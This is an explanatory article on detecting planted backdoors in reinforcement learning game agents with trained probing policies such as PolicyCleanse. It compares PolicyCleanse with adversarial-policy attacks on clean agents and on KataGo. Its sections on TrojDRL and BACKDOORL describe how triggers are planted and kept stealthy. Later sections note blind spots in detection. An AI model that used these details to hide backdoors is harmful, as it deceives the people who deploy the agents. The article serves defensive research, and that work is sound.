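# Finding backdoors in reinforcement learning agents with trained probing policies: PolicyCleanse, its costs and the alternatives

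## What is a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent, and why is its trigger hard to find?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what it does, and changes its behaviour to score higher. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in an agent and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a mark in the agent's input or a particular sequence of moves by an opponent. An agent with a backdoor, called a Trojan agent, plays about as well as a clean one until it meets the trigger, and then it plays to lose. Anyone who obtains an agent from a source they do not control has reason to check it for a backdoor before using it, and the obvious way is to look for the trigger. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a second agent to make the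 first one fail, and some later methods avoid training a second agent. The difficulty of the search depends on the kind of trigger and on how much access the defender has.

A simulator advances in environment steps, or ticks. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is almost always a neural network. An episode is one game from start to finish. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a common training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, PPO runs the current policy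 to collect fresh experience from the simulator. It then makes several passes over that experience, raising the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowering the probability of those that did worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction (commonly 20%) in one round, because larger changes tend to make the policy much worse.

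### What the defender has to work with

The defender is a person or company holding a finished agent that someone else trained. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) describes defenders who outsource training to a malicious developer or download a pre-trained policy from one. In both cases, the developer can depart from normal training in any way they choose. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) also considers outsourced training, along with a weaker attacker who can only tamper with the environment in which the victim trains the agent. Unlike that victim, the defender in PolicyCleanse does not have the training data and so cannot search it for poisoned examples.

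The defender has the agent and a simulator to run it in. Guo and colleagues assume that the defender can place the target agent (the one under inspection) in its environment and read the observations, state transitions and rewards. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) specifies black-box access: the defender can run the agent and watch what it does, but cannot see its parameters. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) also assumes a test environment free of triggers. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has only the final policy and cannot retrain it.

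The assumption that a simulator is available is the most open to question. Chen and colleagues defend it by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems already stress-test policies in simulation before release, and that digital twins (software models of a real plant or network) are becoming more common. That seems fair for robots and wireless networks, but less convincing for a trading agent, whose opponents are much harder to simulate accurately.

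Running the agent through ordinary games, however many, is unlikely to expose the backdoor because those games are unlikely to contain the trigger. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) formally defines the trigger as turning ordinary states into "triggered states", and requires the attacker to keep the two sets from overlapping. A backdoor counts as stealthy when the poisoned policy performs about as well as one trained by the same algorithm without poison. The separation is less strict when the trigger consists of an opponent's moves, because a normal opponent could in principle make them by chance. Inspecting the network is no more promising. Wang and colleagues assume that a user would spot a suspicious branch in a program but cannot find a backdoor among a neural network's parameters.

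### Two kinds of trigger

A perturbation trigger is part of the observation itself. Kiourti and colleagues were the first to demonstrate a training-time Trojan attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. They used six Atari games, in which the observation is the screen image, and their trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner. During training, the attacker stamps the patch on a small share of the frames and sets the reward on those frames to +1 when the agent takes the attacker's chosen action and −1 when it takes any other. Stamping 20,000 frames out of 80 million, or 0.025%, could be enough. With the patch on screen, the agents trained this way took the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time. An untargeted variant, which needed more stamped frames, trains the agent to act at random when the patch appears. In Breakout, the various Trojan agents lost a life after 20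 to 26 stamped frames on average, compared with 723 for a normal agent facing the same patch. Without the patch, the Trojan agents lasted 621 to 741 frames and the normal agent 613, so their ordinary play would not have revealed the backdoor.

Later attacks extend to physical robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports printable triggers that work on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, even though the attacker can alter only part of what the robot observes.

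An adversary-agent trigger consists of another agent's actions, typically over several time steps. Wang and colleagues devised it for settings where nobody can directly edit the victim's observation. In their example, an attacker can drive a car into view of another car's camera but cannot make a landmark disappear. In a two-player game, the attacker controls one player, moves it in a prearranged way, and relies on the victim seeing the movement. The trigger adds no foreign mark to the observation, and every step is a legal move.

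Researchers use different names for these triggers. Guo and Huang divide attacks into perturbation-based and adversary-agent attacks. Yu and colleagues divide triggers into instant and sequential ones. This is nearly the same division, but a pattern spread over successive observations is sequential even though it involves no opponent. Chen and colleagues treat a patch as a trigger of length one, where the attacker's only move is to place the patch, so one search framework can cover both kinds of trigger.

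Wang and colleagues build their Trojan agent out of two policies, one that tries to win and one that tries to lose quickly:

π_Trojan(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger has appeared, and π_win(s) otherwise,

where s is what the agent currently observes. They obtain π_fail by running PPO on the negative of the normal reward, with a fixed penalty for every step that the game goes on. Speed matters because the finished agent is an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, and its memory of the trigger fades within some hundreds of steps. In a race between two humanoids the fast-failing policy lost after 54 steps on average, whereas an agent that did nothing took 110. The attacker then lets the two-policy agent play many games against an opponent who sometimes performs the trigger, and trains the LSTM to imitate the result, so that no visible switch remains in the code.

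Two features of this recipe matter for detection. First, an activated Trojan agent loses quickly, so its return drops. Second, the LSTM never receives a flag for the trigger, so it has to learn to recognise the trigger from its effect on the observations, by generalising from examples.

### The test games

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-player games used to test PolicyCleanse and the later methods. The players are four-legged ants or upright humanoids in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. An action is one continuous number per powered joint, so it has 8 dimensions for an ant and 17 for a humanoid.

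In Run To Goal, the players start face to face, and the first to reach the goal on the far side wins. In You Shall Not Pass, one player runs for a finish line and the other tries to block the way. In Sumo, each player tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round arena. The reward is generally +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. Each player observes the other's relative position and joint angles. An adversary-agent trigger reaches its victim through these observations.

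Wang and colleagues tested their attack on four combinations of game and body, playing each one 1,000 times. Their trigger was standing still, which they thought was different enough from normal play for the victim to recognise but subtle enough for a human to miss. Shifting to the left or bending the left arm also worked.

| Game | Body | Action dimensions | Clean agent wins | Trojan agent wins, no trigger | Trojan agent wins, trigger shown |
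|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run To Goal | Ant | 8 | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run To Goal | Humanoid | 17 | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoid | 17 | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | Humanoid | 17 | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

Without the trigger, the Trojan agents' win rates were within about one percentage point of the clean agents' in every game but Sumo, where they won noticeably less often. The trigger does not always work, and the victims still won between a tenth and a quarter of their games after seeing it. In Run To Goal with humanoids, the trigger turned wins into ties, which rose from 0.7% to 69.3%, while outright defeats became rarer. Such a tie is still bad for the victim, because under the rules of Bansal and colleagues both players receive −1,000 when neither reaches the goal. The return is therefore a better sign of activation than the number of defeats. Guo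 and colleagues also tried to add Sumo with ants, but after dozens of experiments their Trojan agents still mostly stood in place.

### Why methods for image classifiers do not carry over

Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where one of the best-known defences is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to images. If the patch is suspiciously small, a backdoor probably targets that label, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues tried this on their Breakout agents, treating the game's four actions as labels. The method recovered something close to the true patch from a targeted agent, but it failed on the untargeted agent, whose trigger causes a range of actions rather than a single action.

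The method can therefore transfer to a perturbation trigger with one target action, but an adversary-agent trigger undermines most of its assumptions. A classifier's output depends on one image, which is why Guo and colleagues call its triggers stateless, whereas a humanoid's backdoor may depend on a sequence of events. A single frame of an opponent standing still means little, since the opponent may be about to move. The defender also can't simply paste a pattern into the observation, and has to find movements of the opponent's body that produce the pattern through the physics of the game.

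The defender also does not know how long the trigger sequence is. Wang and colleagues tried lengths from 5 to 100 steps, and in Run To Goal with ants the victim's win rate fell from 40.9% with a 5-step trigger to 5.0% with a 100-step one. A longer trigger is stronger but easier to notice, so an attacker might choose any length in that range. The timing varies too. Wang and colleagues placed the trigger at the start in most of the games, but in Sumo it worked best about 60 steps in. The network may also respond best to a different length from the one the attacker chose. Guo and colleagues report a default trigger of 25 steps, but the sequence that worked best on ant agents was 40 steps long.

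The trigger is also hard to find because its effect is delayed. A defender testing a classifier can see immediately whether a patch has changed the output, but an activated Trojan agent takes time to lose, and its first steps look much like ordinary play. Guo and colleagues compared the accumulated rewards of the failing and the winning policy and found them hard to tell apart at the first step but clearly different after about 40 steps. The defender therefore has to let the game run for a while to test each candidate trigger, and cannot tell from a bad outcome which of the earlier moves caused it.

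Continuous actions are a further obstacle. Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, but a humanoid agent's action is 17 continuous numbers, so it has no labels. Kiourti and colleagues noted in 2019 that all known defences relied on discrete outputs.

### How large the search is

Suppose the defender simplifies the search by allowing each joint only two settings, such as full force in one direction or the other. A humanoid with 17 joints then has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible actions at every step. The default trigger length is 25 steps, so there are (2¹⁷)²⁵ = 2⁴²⁵, or about 10¹²⁸, possible sequences. The ant has 8 joints, which gives 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, sequences of the same length. If the defender allows for triggers of up to 40 steps, the humanoid's count rises to about 10²⁰⁵. By comparison, Chen and colleagues search for a patch in an Atari frame by dividing the screen into 49 squares and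 masking them one at a time.

A search can cover only a tiny fraction of the 10¹²⁸ sequences, but finding a trigger is easier than that number suggests because many sequences activate the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested this most directly by letting the opponent move at random. For each of 500 environment seeds (random numbers that fix an episode's starting conditions), they ran up to 1,000 episodes and checked whether any random sequence activated the backdoor. One did on 58.6% of the seeds with ants and on 3.0% with humanoids. If each episode tries one sequence and all seeds are equally hard, which is a rough assumption, about one sequence in 1,100 works for ants and one in 33,000 for humanoids.

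The ant figure is less reliable than the humanoid figure, because Chen and colleagues count a trigger for ants when the agent's return is an extreme outlier, whereas a humanoid has to fall over. But their own, much stronger search found no triggers in clean agents, so general clumsiness is unlikely to explain the hits.

This is probably because the Trojan agent's network generalised from examples of the trigger, so other sequences that share the features it learned will also work. Guo and colleagues call such a sequence a pseudo-trigger when a defender finds it. In several games, the pseudo-triggers they found looked similar to the attacker's trigger but did not match it, and they note that defenders of image classifiers see the same thing. In Sumo, the backdoor depended so little on the exact trigger that even an untrained policy's movements could activate it.

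One in 33,000 is still too rare for random guessing within 1,000 episodes, as the 3.0% success rate on humanoids shows. The defender needs a search that uses failed attempts to guide later ones. With black-box access, the search can use the target agent's return, because a sequence that makes the agent play somewhat worse may be close to one that makes it collapse. PolicyCleanse trains its second policy on this signal. The signal doesn't help if only one exact pattern triggers the backdoor, because patterns that are almost right have no effect, and the defender faces all 10¹²⁸ possibilities.

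## How does PolicyCleanse train a second policy to find the trigger?

PolicyCleanse turns the search for a trigger into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The defender trains a new policy, the probing policy, to control the opponent and rewards it when the target agent does badly. Guo, Li and Liu first described the method in February 2022, in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, under the name TrojanSeeker. The 2023 conference version, which uses the name PolicyCleanse, trains the probing policy in the same way but differs in its argument for why the method works and its rule for declaring an agent infected.

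For one environment seed, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the target agent, so that it plays but no longer learns.
2. Start a game from the seed and let the probing policy control the opponent for N steps. N is 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids.
3. Hold the opponent still for another M = 50 steps and add up the target's rewards over that period.
4. Give the probing policy a final reward of +1,000 if the target has collapsed and −1,000 if it has not.
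5. Update the probing policy with PPO and go back to step 2, until a sequence passes the test or the training budget runs out.

Guo and colleagues call the first N steps the performing phase and the M steps after them the observing phase.

### Turning a two-player game into a one-player game

Freezing the target makes the learning problem much easier. When both players learn, each faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing, so a strategy that worked earlier may stop working. A frozen player is effectively part of the environment, so any single-agent algorithm can train the other player. Wang and colleagues also freeze one player when they build the backdoor, and train the other to lose to it. PolicyCleanse instead freezes the suspected loser and trains its opponent.

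Guo and colleagues use a small network for the probing policy, with two layers of 64 neurons and roughly 13,000 adjustable weights for an ant or 30,000 for a humanoid. The Trojan agents are LSTMs with two layers of 128 neurons. The probing policy has no memory, but it can still produce a movement that lasts many steps because its observations include the positions of its own joints, which show how far the movement has progressed.

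### The objective

Training looks for the network parameters θ that maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · (−R_T(t)), summed from t = 0 to N − 1, plus γᴺ · R_end

where R_T(t) is the target's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor (0.995) and R_end is the final reward of +1,000 or −1,000.

The sum covers the performing phase and contains the target's reward with the sign reversed, so the probing policy gains a point for every point the target loses. R_end represents the result of the observing phase. Guo and colleagues take its two values from the games' own rewards for winning and losing, and they treat step N as the end of the game for PPO. The probing policy chooses no actions during the wait, so those 50 steps affect its training only through R_end.

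The final reward dominates the objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a humanoid target earns 1 point per step during the 10-step performing phase, so the probing policy collects about −10 points. Discounted to the start of the episode, the final reward is +951 or −951 points, so a successful sequence scores about +941 and an unsuccessful one about −961.

PPO then divides the credit among the actions. For each action it estimates an advantage, which is how much better the episode went than a learned forecast had predicted. With the settings Guo and colleagues report, a forecast error at the end of a 10-step sequence counts towards the first action's advantage at about 60% of its size. At the end of a 40-step sequence, it counts at only about 11%, and the first action gets the rest of its credit indirectly, as the forecasts improve over many episodes. A long trigger is therefore harder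 to learn than a short one, even apart from the larger number of possible sequences.

### Why the probing policy stops and waits

The observing phase gives an activated agent's losses time to become clear, which takes about 40 steps. In the experiment that revealed this delay, the opponent moved at random, and Guo and colleagues conclude that an activated agent keeps failing even when its opponent moves at random or stands still. The defender can therefore stop the opponent after it performs a candidate trigger and watch whether the agent fails.

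Waiting probably also helps to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary weakness, although Guo and colleagues give only the delay as their reason. An opponent that could act for the whole game might learn to lower the target's reward without any trigger, by tackling the target or blocking its path. A motionless opponent is much less able to do this, but a push in the last steps of the performing phase could still make the target fall during the wait.

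The wait has to be long enough for the failure to develop but end before the target's memory of the trigger fades. Guo and colleagues tried waits of 20 to 60 steps on humanoids, using 50 agents and 60 environment seeds. Detection improved as the wait grew and was best at 50 steps. They report the same for ants.

| Setting | Ants (Run To Goal) | Humanoids (Run To Goal, You Shall Not Pass, Sumo) |
|---|---|---|
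| Numbers in each observation | 122 | 380 (395 in Sumo) |
| Performing phase, N | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| Observing phase, M | 50 steps | 50 steps |
| Average time for a fast-failing policy to lose | 223 steps | 54, 63 and 40 steps |
| Sign of a collapse | Unusually low reward | A fall |

The losing times in the table come from Wang and colleagues and fit the choice of M fairly well for humanoids. Ten steps of acting and 50 of waiting add up to 60, about how long a fast-failing humanoid takes to lose.

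The choice of N is harder to justify in advance. The attacker's default trigger lasts 25 steps, so the probing policy for humanoids has less than half that time to activate the backdoor. It can still succeed, probably because humanoid agents react to short movements. When Wang and colleagues used 10-step triggers, humanoid victims won only 9% to 20% of their games after seeing the trigger. Ant victims still won 32% with a 10-step trigger, and their win rate fell to 17% only with a 30-step trigger. This may be why ants need a longer performing phase.

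Guo and colleagues chose N partly from such results and partly by trying values on a separate set of Trojan agents. A defender examining an agent for a new game has no such set and would have to guess N or repeat the search with several values, which would take more computation.

### Setting the threshold for ants

An ant has four legs and is hard to knock over. A fast-failing ant takes 223 steps to lose, but the search covers only 90, so the game is far from finished when the search ends. Guo and colleagues therefore judge ants by their reward, which requires them to decide how low a reward must be to count as a collapse.

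They begin by measuring how the target normally performs. Guo and colleagues let it play 500 times against a passive opponent, add up its reward over M steps in each run, and reverse the sign. A higher value therefore means worse play. Let m be the median of these 500 values. The spread around it is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from m:

MAD = median of |Rᵢ − m|

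Like the standard deviation, the MAD measures spread, but a few extreme runs hardly affect it. Half of the values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. One standard deviation is therefore MAD ÷ 0.6745, or 1.4826 × MAD.

For each candidate sequence, the defender computes R_sum, the target's reward over the observing phase with the sign reversed, and places it on this scale:

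anomaly index = (R_sum − m) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

The sequence counts as a pseudo-trigger if the index is at least 4. Rearranging gives the threshold:

R_sum ≥ m + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

Suppose the median is −20 and the MAD is 5 (both invented numbers), so the target normally earns about 20 points during the wait. The threshold for R_sum is −20 + 4 × 1.4826 × 5, or about 9.7, so the target has to lose almost 10 points in that time to count as activated. If it earns nothing, R_sum is 0 and the index is 2.7, which is below the cutoff of 4. If it loses 15 points, the index is 4.7 and the sequence passes.

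Guo and colleagues take the cut-off of 4 from their earlier work on image classifiers rather than deriving it for these games. If the rewards followed a normal distribution, a value this extreme would occur by chance about once in 32,000 runs. That margin is narrow for a search that may try thousands of sequences on each of several hundred seeds. The better reason to accept the cut-off is that searches on clean ants produced no pseudo-triggers.

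Chen and colleagues use the same rule and give the full formula. In their text, they compare the anomaly index with the threshold, but the threshold is in units of reward, so the correct quantity to compare with it is R_sum.

Measuring normal play against a passive opponent can also hide a backdoor triggered by standing still, the default trigger in the attack of Wang and colleagues. If an ant carries that backdoor, the 500 reference runs are likely to activate it, and the median will describe an agent that is already failing. The test would then probably miss the backdoor, because a candidate sequence would have to make the agent fail far worse. Guo and colleagues gave each of their Trojan agents different random trigger actions, so their experiments would not have revealed this problem. Chen and colleagues largely avoid it by taking their reference values from 500 random action sequences.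 A random sequence will occasionally activate the backdoor, but a few activations among 500 runs barely change the median or the MAD.

### The test for humanoids

For humanoids, the defender only has to check whether the target falls during the wait. Guo and colleagues reason that a Trojan humanoid has to fall to lose. Chen and colleagues use the same criterion and detect a fall by a sudden drop in the height of the body's centre of mass.

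This test needs no reference runs and no reward threshold. It also avoids the blind spot for a motionless trigger, because an agent with that backdoor would tend to fall during the wait whatever the probing policy had done beforehand. But the test assumes that the attacker wants the agent to fall. A humanoid whose backdoor made it walk slowly in the wrong direction without falling would pass as clean. The ant test would be more likely to detect this backdoor, since it measures the reward and doesn't depend on how the agent fails.

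A defender who moves to a new task therefore has to choose between a general statistical test and a specific sign of failure. Chen and colleagues recommend using the reward when it reflects the damage well, and a rule written for the task when it does not. In their simulated wireless network, for example, a sequence counts as a trigger if it disconnects another user whose signal had been stable.

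### One probing policy for each environment seed

Guo and colleagues train a separate probing policy for each environment seed and keep the seed fixed throughout training, because a backdoor does not activate from every starting position. In the 2022 version, it activates from about 70% of initial states. If the starting position changed between episodes, the same movement might earn +1,000 in one game and −1,000 in another, and PPO would have to average over many games to learn from the difference. With a fixed seed, the probing policy trains from the same starting position until it finds a sequence of movements that activates the backdoor or the budget runs out.

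The resulting policy may be useless from any other starting position. This matters little for detection, where the defender wants to know whether a backdoor exists. The runs are independent, so they can proceed in parallel. The trigger detection success rate (TDSR) is the share of seeds on which the search finds a trigger.

In the 2022 version of the paper, Guo and colleagues declared an agent infected if this share exceeded a threshold. They gave 10% as an example, which would require more than 50 successes with 500 seeds. In the conference version, one success on any seed is enough.

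The newer rule makes detection much more sensitive. If the search succeeds on 30% of seeds, then five independent seeds will produce at least one success 83% of the time. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. If a clean agent fails the test by accident on one seed in 1,000, the newer rule would wrongly flag it about 39% of the time over 500 seeds, while the older rule would almost never do so. The one-success rule is therefore safe only if accidental successes are extremely rare or the number of seeds is small. Guo and colleagues observed no accidental successes on their clean agents, which supports the rule for these games but does not guarantee that it is safe for others.

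### Trigger smoothness

The final reward is all or nothing, which makes learning harder. In the invented ant example, a sequence that brings R_sum to 9 just misses the threshold but earns the same −1,000 as one that has no effect. The 2022 version addresses this with a property it calls smooth degradation, or trigger smoothness, which means that sequences close to the attacker's trigger also harm the agent, and closer ones harm it more.

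Guo and colleagues tested this by adding random changes, up to a set magnitude, to the actions of the known trigger. They played 1,000 games for each environment. The Trojan agent failed most often after the exact trigger, and its failure rate fell smoothly as the changes grew. Their plots cover You Shall Not Pass and Run To Goal with both bodies.

Because the failure rate changes smoothly, PPO can improve the probing policy gradually even though each episode ends in +1,000 or −1,000. The probing policy chooses its actions with some randomness, so it performs a slightly different sequence in each episode. If its typical sequence is far from the trigger, perhaps one episode in 100 succeeds. PPO makes the actions in that episode more likely, which moves the typical sequence closer to the trigger, and then perhaps one episode in 20 succeeds.

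However, the experiment explores only the neighbourhood of a trigger that the researchers already knew. A probing policy starts from random movements, which may be far from that trigger, and the results do not show how far the slope extends. The conference version no longer mentions smoothness, without explaining why, and motivates the method only by the drop in the activated agent's reward. Some of its results suggest that the search does not simply climb towards the attacker's trigger. In a two-dimensional map of action sequences from the ant game, the pseudo-triggers form a group apart from normal play, and the real trigger lies on the boundary between the two groups. Such maps distort distances, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the view that many different sequences can activate the backdoor.

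Smoothness also does not explain how the search reaches its first success. Until then, every episode on a seed ends with the same reward of −1,000, which cannot favour one action over another. If the defender stops at the first success, as the infection rule allows, the large final reward may contribute little to detection. Something else must help, at least on humanoids, where Chen and colleagues found that PolicyCleanse did far better than uniformly random actions with the same number of episodes. The policy most likely learns from the target's reward during the performing phase, which varies from one sequence to another even when none of them succeeds. Alternatively, an untrained network may already move in ways that activate the backdoor more often than uniformly random actions do. No published experiment separates the two explanations, but a simple test would be to remove the per-step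 rewards and see how far the success rate falls.

### What access the method needs

The defender must be able to run the target agent in a simulator for many episodes, control its opponent, and restart the game from a chosen seed. The defender also needs the target's reward at each step. The simulator supplies this, so the agent's developer only has to provide the agent. For humanoids, the defender also has to see whether the agent has fallen.

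Guo and colleagues state that detection does not require the target's parameters. PPO computes gradients for the probing policy but not through the target, which it treats as part of the environment. The defender also does not need the target's value network, which predicts the agent's return during training and which suppliers need not deliver with the finished policy. The defender therefore needs only black-box access to the target and a reward signal.

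Because PolicyCleanse has to control an opponent, it can find only adversary-agent triggers. A probing policy that moves a humanoid's joints cannot place a patch of pixels on an Atari screen. Guo and Huang therefore class PolicyCleanse among the defences that handle only one type of attack.

Unlike detection, removing a backdoor with PolicyCleanse requires access to the target's parameters, because the removal step fine-tunes the target on corrected examples of play. Chen and colleagues give each method a single row in their comparison table and list PolicyCleanse as a fine-tuning method that requires the model's parameters. This is correct for detection and removal together but misleading for detection alone. A company that only has to decide whether to accept a supplier's agent could run the search through an interface that returns only the agent's actions, if the supplier allows enough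 episodes.

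## How well does PolicyCleanse work, and does a found trigger prove a backdoor?

In the original experiments, published in 2023, PolicyCleanse classified every agent correctly within 2,500 training iterations. Guo and colleagues tested 50 Trojan agents and 50 clean agents for each of four combinations of game and body: Run To Goal with ants, and Run To Goal, You Shall Not Pass and Sumo with humanoids. Over 500 environment seeds, the search found a pseudo-trigger within 2,000 iterations on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids, and it found none in the clean agents. These rates were sufficient because one success is enough to declare an agent infected.

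The two percentages are minimums, and they probably come from the weaker backdoors in the test. Most of the Trojan agents respond to the trigger by failing as fast as they can, as in the BACKDOORL attack, but Guo and colleagues also built agents that move at random or stand still. These agents failed at most 39.4% of the time with ants and 75.9% with humanoids, and the search found their triggers less often.

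Re-tests in 2026 gave weaker results. Chen and colleagues found triggers with PolicyCleanse on about 60% of seeds for both bodies, and random movements did almost as well on ants. Guo and Huang used PolicyCleanse for a harder task, identifying the individual steps at which a backdoor is active, and measured an average AUROC of 0.718 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### Seeds, waiting time and trigger length

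To see how many seeds a defender needs, Guo and colleagues drew seeds at random 1,000 times for each of 50 Trojan agents. They detected about 80% of the backdoors in three of the four games with one seed, and all of them with three or more.

These two figures are consistent, because a search that succeeds on 80% of seeds will fail on three independent seeds only 0.8% of the time. But they don't fit the minimums above, since at 11.6% per seed, three seeds would expose only 31% of ant agents. The agents in this test must have had backdoors that were much easier to activate, presumably the fast-failing kind. Three seeds are therefore enough to catch an attacker who wants a quick and reliable defeat, but a weaker backdoor requires more seeds.

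More seeds cannot make up for a wait that is too short. In the waiting-time experiment, shorter waits reduced detection even though each agent had 60 seeds.

Guo and colleagues also varied the length of the attacker's trigger while keeping the probing policy's settings fixed. The search worked at every length they tried and succeeded on more seeds when the trigger was longer. This fits BACKDOORL's earlier finding that longer triggers do more damage. An attacker who shortens the trigger to avoid detection would therefore probably weaken the backdoor.

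The results for Sumo are hard to interpret, because even an untrained probing policy may make the Trojan agent fall. Guo and colleagues suggest that the agent has overfitted to the movements of normal opponents and fails against almost anything else. A high success rate in Sumo is therefore weak evidence that training the probing policy helps. An agent that falls whenever its opponent does something unfamiliar will fail the test even if nobody planted a backdoor in it.

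### How pseudo-triggers compare with true triggers

Guo and colleagues exposed Trojan agents to both the attacker's trigger and the pseudo-triggers and tracked the agents' rewards step by step. The rewards fell in a similar way after either kind of trigger.

The pseudo-triggers' movements match the true trigger's less closely. They look similar in several games, but only in still images of the last step of each sequence, which are weak evidence about a movement that lasts many steps. In two-dimensional maps of the action sequences, the pseudo-triggers were separate from ordinary play in all four games. The humanoid pseudo-triggers lay close to the true trigger, but the ant pseudo-triggers did not. An exact match is impossible with the default settings because the probing policy acts for a different number of steps than the attacker's trigger.

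The similar damage is less informative than it seems, because the search keeps only sequences that make the agent do badly. Chen and colleagues likewise define a valid trigger as a sequence that leads to low returns for the agent. Neither criterion involves an attacker. If clean agents can also fail badly when an opponent moves in odd but legal ways, a successful search shows that the agent has a weakness, but not that somebody planted it.

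### Clean agents also have losing sequences

Three years before PolicyCleanse, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Policies* that a very similar method could make agents collapse even when they had no planted backdoor. They froze the victim and trained an opponent against it with PPO, without access to the victim's parameters. The victims came from the same family of MuJoCo games. Bansal and colleagues had trained them by self-play, in which agents practise against earlier versions of their opponents, and had released them publicly.

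In You Shall Not Pass, the trained opponent won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. The trained opponent dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it. Training the opponent took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

To test whether the victim was failing because of what it saw, Gleave and colleagues then replaced its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked victim beat the same adversary in 99% of games, although it did worse against a normal opponent, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversary therefore works through the victim's observations, as an adversary-agent trigger does. Strange behaviour alone isn't enough, since opponents that moved at random or exerted no force won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo.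 Like a Trojan agent, the victim plays well against most opponents, including odd ones, but fails in response to particular movements that reinforcement learning can find.

The weakness varied between agents. In Sumo with humanoids, a player that falls loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. Ants were much harder to attack. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values in the victim's observation, 15 for ants compared with 24 for humanoids. A natural weakness is therefore a more plausible explanation for a humanoid's collapse than for an ant's.

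These humanoids are not very skilled, which might explain their failures. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked a much stronger player, KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture.

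KataGo looks like a Trojan agent because it is superhuman in ordinary games but blunders after a particular pattern of legal moves. A planted backdoor is an unlikely explanation, because other superhuman programs share the weakness. The adversary also won some games against them without further training, and human experts who learned the strategy could beat several of them consistently.

This suggests that a defender could supplement PolicyCleanse by trying a pseudo-trigger on an independently trained agent for the same game. If that agent collapses too, a shared weakness is more likely than a backdoor. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the Sumo victims show that a natural weakness can also be limited to one agent.

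### Repairing the agent does not identify the cause

A defender might instead train the agent to withstand the pseudo-trigger and search again, expecting to find nothing if the backdoor is gone. Gleave and colleagues tried this with their clean victim in You Shall Not Pass. Further training cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the retrained victims won at least as often as the original had. They used a different method, lying on the ground to trip the runner.

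*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the known attack to its training. The resulting program resisted the original adversary, but a new one beat it in 91% of games with a different trick. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. A freshly trained adversary then beat the final program in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the program's training compute, although it won only 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and an adversary won 78% of games against it. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but none of the defences held against an attacker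 who could train again.

The pattern also appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. The attacker's success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2% after the network was trained against such attacks, but a new attacker found a different weak point.

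Finding a second pseudo-trigger after a repair is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. These results also suggest that many clean agents have some sequence that defeats them, which a long enough search with enough freedom would find. If so, PolicyCleanse's record of not flagging clean agents must depend partly on the limits it places on the search.

### Why PolicyCleanse found nothing in clean agents

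Guo and colleagues argue that their pseudo-triggers are not natural weaknesses of this kind. Their search found no triggers in clean agents, and most pseudo-triggers were close to the true trigger and far from ordinary play.

The second reason is weaker. A real defender does not know the true trigger, so they cannot make the comparison. Even in these experiments, the ant pseudo-triggers were an exception. Distance from ordinary play does not help either, because an adversary lying contorted on the ground is also far from it.

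The observing phase, which Guo and colleagues do not mention in this reply, makes the first reason more convincing. The probing policy has to stop acting before the defender measures the damage, whereas Gleave and colleagues let their adversary act for the whole game. The results can be compared fairly directly in You Shall Not Pass, where the clean agents in both experiments were simple feed-forward networks. A full-game adversary beat one of them 86% of the time, but 10 steps of movement followed by a pause never produced a detection. A Trojan agent, by contrast, has a memory that can keep it failing after the trigger ends.

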